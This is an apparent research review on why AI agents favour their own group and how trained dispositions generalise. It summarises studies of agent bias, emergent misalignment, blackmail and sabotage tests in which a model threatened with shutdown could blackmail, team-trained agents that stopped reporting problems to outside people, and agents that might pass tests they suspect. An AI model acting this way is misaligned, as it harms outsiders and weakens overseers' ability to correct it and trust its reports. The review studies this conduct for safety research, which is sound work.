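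When both recipients came from the same group, agents chose columns averaging between 6.5 and 6.9. When the recipients came from different groups, the averages in three versions of the table were 4.7, 4.2 and 2.8. But when agents read that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the bias disappeared and the averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0.

The protection depended on the agents believing that real humans were involved. When Wang and colleagues added notes to the agents' memories suggesting otherwise, the averages fell again, to 6.3, 3.1 and 2.8. Being human therefore worked as a recognition cue that an intruder could tamper with, like the odour of an ant colony. Despite the paper's title, the agents treated people as outsiders only after someone had undermined their belief that the people were real.

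Those agents could not keep the points they gave away, so their favouritism required no sacrifice. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen tested whether agents still favour their group when giving does require a sacrifice. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divided points for ten rounds, and then each made separate decisions about one member of each group. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus those it gave to the other, out of 10.

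In GPT-4.1 mini, a group label with no history produced 6.2 points of favouritism when agents had to give everything away, but only 1.8 when they could keep points. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect, median favouritism fell similarly, from about 6 points to about 2. When agents could keep points, favouritism depended more on what they had seen their groups do than on the label. In 11 of 15 models, ten rounds of history added about 3.5 to 8 points, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label.

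Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. When the script showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, all 15 models did the same, by up to 9 points. Most also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group. GPT-6 Astra had split its points equally in 590 of 592 decisions, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a script in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8 points after that script, but it copied generosity towards outsiders.

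These findings make it harder to treat a model's scope of cooperation as fixed, since ten rounds of other agents' behaviour could reverse it. In the weaker models, the effect of this history also depended on the prompt's wording, and a plain-prose prompt eliminated it in GPT-4.1 mini. The nine strongest models showed the effect under every wording Chen tried.

### Labels, weights and trust

Group labels can also divide agents that share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups of 9 to 25 agents agree on a leader or on whom to remove. When agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions by family, although nobody gained by it. The factions followed the displayed names even after the researchers shuffled them, so agents sided with others that had the same name rather than the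 same underlying model. Showing the names lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, and the factions disappeared when the names were hidden.

The same kind of cue influences whose answers a model adopts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions along with a wrong answer shared by seven supposed peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group. With arbitrary colour groups, this rose to 16.4% for peers of the model's own colour and fell to 4.2% for peers of the other colour. The models switched 17.4% of the time with AI peers and 11.8% with human peers, though the rate for human peers was not significantly below the 13.3% for peers without a group. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these differences.

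### Human text or team reward

Models could have learned to favour their own side from human writing, which is full of loyalty to families, teams and nations. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to such writing but did not test this. Alternatively, training several agents for a joint result could have taught models to favour whoever seems to be on their team.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, show that text alone can change how a model treats others. They trained versions of one model on matched sets of documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI. The users in each set mostly wanted either to help others or to exploit them. In a later game, each version had $10 and could send some to a partner, who received triple that amount and could return a share. After reading a partner's record of ten exploitative exchanges, the version trained on exploitative users sent a person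 $0.08 on average, while the version trained on helpful users sent $4.30. The first version sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was directed at people. The two versions differed less in how they treated unfamiliar AI agents than in how they treated unfamiliar people.

These documents changed the model's beliefs about users even when the exploitative ones made up only 1% of the training text. So ordinary writing about groups could plausibly influence a model too, but Kumar and colleagues did not test whether such writing caused the group biases seen in other experiments.

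The evidence for team reward comes from *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which measured cooperation while training a model to act as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists that shared weights and a single reward. As training continued, agents thought more about one another and offered more help, although cooperation did not improve in every test. In two of three safety scenarios, they also became less likely to report problems to people outside the company, but they almost always refused to take part in the harm themselves.

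Selection among teams might produce this combination of more help for colleagues and less candour towards people. Zarov and colleagues suspect a simpler explanation, that training never rewarded outside reporting. They had no comparison model trained with individual rewards, so the changes could also come from long training on tasks that didn't involve people.

Human text is the better explanation for the bias towards arbitrary labels. A team reward is unlikely to have taught a model to prefer the colour blue, and the bias already appeared in GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, probably before developers trained many models in teams. Later models don't show a steady trend that either explanation would predict. In Chen's task without a price, the label effect was 3.8 points in GPT-4o, 9.6 in GPT-5.6 Terra and zero in GPT-6 Astra. Neither explanation accounts well for why models exempt humans.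 Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may be responsible, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human anyway.

Team reward better explains why agents that work together help each other even when helping leaves them worse off, because individually rewarded agents rarely succeeded in the number-sharing task. It is also possible that models first learn many kinds of loyalty from human writing, and a team reward then strengthens the kind that helps the team.

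### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could test this by crossing the two kinds of training. Following the method of Kumar and colleagues, they would train two versions of one model on matched sets of documents. In one set, people and AI systems would favour their own groups, and in the other they would treat outsiders and insiders alike. Researchers would then train one copy of each version with a team reward and another with individual rewards, using the same tasks, to produce four models. All four would need the same fixed agents as teammates, because the behaviour a model observes can also change whom it favours.

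Afterwards, each model could give up credits or preferred tasks to help a teammate, a copy from outside the team, a different model or a person. The prompts would need several wordings, and some would have to mislabel partners, to find out whether a model's help depends on what a partner is called or on whether the partner shares its weights.

If favouritism comes from human text, models trained on the two sets of documents should differ in favouritism before any reward training begins, and the difference should persist under both rewards. If it comes from team reward, models with a team reward should favour teammates more than models with individual rewards do, even after training on documents about impartial people. If reward mainly strengthens favouritism learned from text, a team reward should increase favouritism most in the model trained on documents about loyal groups.

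## How far a trained disposition carries

A team reward can make an agent more helpful to its teammates, but it doesn't determine what the agent counts as a teammate. If every teammate in training is a copy of the agent, writes in the same message format and needs help, the agent could learn to help because of any of these features.

### Four rules with the same score

Suppose a rule *g* assigns an action to every situation. Its average reward in training is

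J(g) = Σₛ p(s) R(s, g(s))

Here *p(s)* is how often training produces the situation *s*, and *R* is the reward for taking the rule's action there. Situations that never come up have a *p(s)* of zero and contribute nothing. If two rules lead to the same action in every situation that comes up, they get the same reward, and more training of the same kind will not favor one over the other.

The table lists four such rules and whether each would lead the agent to help someone in need who is not on its team.

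| Rule the agent learned | Unfamiliar AI | Copy on a rival team | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help my teammates | No | No | No |
| Help copies of me | No | Yes | No |
| Help anyone who writes in my team's format | Only if it uses the format | Only if it uses the format | Only if they use the format |
| Help anyone in need | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model may follow a mixture of these rules, but researchers can distinguish between them by choosing the model's partners carefully. An agent that helps copies of itself would help a rival copy that writes in plain English, while an agent that relies on the message format would not. The agent that relies on the format would, however, help a person or an attacker who had learned it.

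Agents helped one another on OpenAI's test in July 2026, but this doesn't show which rule they had learned, because nearly all of them were copies sharing one message board. They didn't warn any human, which is evidence against a general rule of helping anyone in need but is consistent with any of the narrower rules.

AI researchers had already studied this problem in agents that learned a single game from scratch, and called it goal misgeneralization. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Agents missed the coin less often if it had been somewhere else in a few of the training levels. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following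 an expert partner. When it was paired with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Those agents started training from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about loyalty, kindness and crime, so a few narrow examples can bring out a much broader pattern of behaviour. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

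Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far beyond that subject. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The financial examples fitted a narrow rule about money and a general disregard for the user equally well.

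Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task in search of a narrower solution, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned in general. They could also partly predict how badly a model would answer a question after fine-tuning from its internal activity when it read the same question before fine-tuning. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence which of several equally successful rules it adopts.

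The damage is also uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because two models can have the same overall rate of bad answers but go wrong in different ways. Researchers could learn little from an overall rate about whom a model had stopped helping.

Betley and colleagues also found that the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but writing it no longer implied any disregard for the user. Help for teammates might likewise generalise differently depending on whether it looked like kindness to someone in trouble or loyalty to one side, but these experiments did not test this.

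Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI added to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning a small number of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a comparison model with the same starting point and amount of computation. When the researchers added only health conversations, the model also became less deceptive outside health. When they left out health and science conversations, its answers about health still improved.

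The trained model was harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, and its behaviour also worsened less when the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. The second result is weaker, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and ordinary training might have provided some of the protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe benchmarks of honesty, safety and good advice, but a model could do well on all of them and still favour a copy of itself over a stranger when it could help only one.

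### Advice to people and the model's own conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that how widely narrow training spreads depends on what the examples contain, so developers can't assume that a model taught to behave well in a few situations will behave well in the rest. The main experiments, run at Anthropic, used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

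The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas much like the tests. The assistant behaved well in every dilemma. They then tried a version in which the assistant also reasoned openly about its ethics. Finally, they replaced the dilemmas with conversations in which a person faces an ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
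|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on such audits. Anthropic had used that kind of data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

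An assistant that resists temptation in thousands of similar stories could be following a rule about that kind of story. Such a rule would be little help in advising someone on a copyright dispute, so fewer narrow rules could account for good answers in the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The effect also depended on Claude rewriting each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

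Work at Google DeepMind also suggests that the answers in training data matter more than the choice of questions. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini that had picked up a tendency to blackmail in the same kind of test after being trained to imitate another model's answers. Deleting a small set of prompts from the training data did not remove the tendency, but having a different model answer those prompts did. A developer who deletes every visible example of favouritism towards AI teammates might therefore still pass it on through the remaining answers.

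In Anthropic's research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its restraint seems to have been tied to the Claude character, so a subagent working under another name might show less of it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning in Haiku-class models, but the tasks in that training also aimed to make the models harmless. A reward for helping teammates at other people's expense would be a harder test. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards when its training encourages this.

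Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a more pessimistic account of the company's experience. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best on three tests and an audit, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out.

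### A cooperative model in a new society

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperation learned in one game would carry over to a very different one. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five vote to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. In a normal round, both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6.

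Qwen learned to imitate the arguments for cooperation that another model, Kimi-K2, had made to its teammates over 10,000 games. The training did not use a team reward.

The researchers then put 100 trained agents into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather sugar and spice and starve if they run out of either. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they need to trade, but either side can break a deal after agreeing to it. A second population of 100 ran on the original Qwen. Agents in both populations had instructions to exploit others. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the original model. Among the trained agents, 85% of deaths were from old age and the rest from starvation. In the second population, 13% of deaths were from old age.

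This is good evidence that the disposition transferred between tasks, but it provides little evidence about scope. Each trained agent met only copies of itself, so an agent that cooperated only with its copies would have done just as well. Completing a trade also isn't a sacrifice, since each side needs what the other has.

Hsing and colleagues came closer to testing scope in a further Sugarscape experiment, which mixed trained and untrained agents in different proportions. Trained agents completed trades in at least 97% of encounters with each other and in 76% to 83% of encounters with untrained agents. Untrained agents completed trades in 30% to 38% of encounters with each other. The trained agents therefore also cooperated with agents that lacked their training. Their lower completion rate with untrained agents doesn't show favouritism, because the untrained agents may have been the ones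 that refused to trade.

In the mixed experiment, the trained agents began with altruistic beliefs and the untrained ones with neutral beliefs, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also included no human participants. The training examples favoured a broad rule, because cooperating in the Red-Black Game means helping a rival team, and the researchers kept only examples that appealed to everyone's welfare, regardless of how the rival had behaved. An agent rewarded for one team's success would have much less reason to learn such a rule.

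Hsing and colleagues also found that a trained agent could persuade others to cooperate. One trained agent among four original agents raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated only 38% of the time. Conversely, a single agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%. A model's scope of cooperation could therefore grow or shrink after training, depending on what other agents tell it.

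### Counting people's success in the reward

If an agent's training partners shape whom it helps later, developers could include people among those partners. One proposal is to train agents with different goals and abilities together and make each agent's reward depend partly on how well the others do, including much weaker ones. Similarly, Ngo guesses that human altruism would be broader if people had evolved in cooperation with other species.

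A person's mere presence would not be enough. Suppose that an act of help lowers the team's score by *c* and benefits a person by *b*, and that the reward counts the person's benefit with a weight of *h*. Training then favours the act when

hb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with *h*, the weight the reward gives to the person's gain, in place of relatedness. If help lowers the team's score by 1 and gives the person 3, the reward falls by 1 when *h* is 0, stays the same when *h* is one third, and rises by 2 when *h* is 1. Adding people to training without counting their success would usually teach agents to ignore them, although Radke's agents sometimes learned to help rival teams at a loss.

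Weighting everyone equally causes a different problem. If the reward adds up everyone's success, a gain of 0.01 points for each of 1,000 copies outweighs one person's loss of 5 points. An agent that had learned to value the total might create more copies that are easy to satisfy.

Even a well-chosen weight leaves the agent's motive uncertain. An agent that helps people in training might want them to succeed, want a high reward, or expect them to help it in return.

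| What the agent wants | In training, with a score and repayment | Help earns a score but no repayment | Help earns neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's success | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A high reward | Helps | Helps | Does not help |
| Repayment | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |

Developers can train agents with people who can't repay the agents' help, which should discourage help that depends on repayment. They can't train directly on help that earns no score, because training works by scoring what the agent does. They can only test for it, and an agent that suspects a test may help in order to pass. Reading the agent's written reasoning may not reveal its motive either, since a model can solve some problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

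An agent trained with rewards need not learn to want reward for its own sake. Training strengthens whatever motives led to high scores, and the agent might learn a simple one, such as never destroying another agent, before it understands that anyone is scoring it. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people feel affection for their children, and often for other people's children and for animals. Motives learned this way can be weak, however. Most people wish beetles no harm, but few would move a building to spare a nest of them.

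The worry about repayment has more direct evidence behind it. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained cooperated because it benefited them, yet the researchers suggest that training against varied partners could be a scalable way to make large general-purpose models cooperative. People could rely on this kind of cooperation only while they were able to reward or punish an agent's behaviour.

An agent that trains with human teammates may learn to help only the people it works for. That would leave out people like the staff of Hugging Face, who were not on any team with OpenAI's agents. The training would need to include bystanders who never do anything for the agents but whose losses still lower the reward. Developers could leave some kinds of bystander out of training, such as people who write in another language, and then test whether the agents help them too. Most of the people in training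 would probably be simulated, because a training run needs so many attempts. That adds another risk, since the agents that Wang and colleagues studied stopped exempting humans from their group bias once they doubted that the humans were real.

The closest existing trial is OpenAI's training on beneficial traits, which rewarded concern for human welfare directly and improved behaviour well beyond the training conversations. It did not reward a team's joint result, so it does not show whether concern for outsiders would survive a reward that favours teammates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Developers who applied it while training on a team reward might learn, before release, whether help for bystanders was becoming rarer and which part of the training was responsible.
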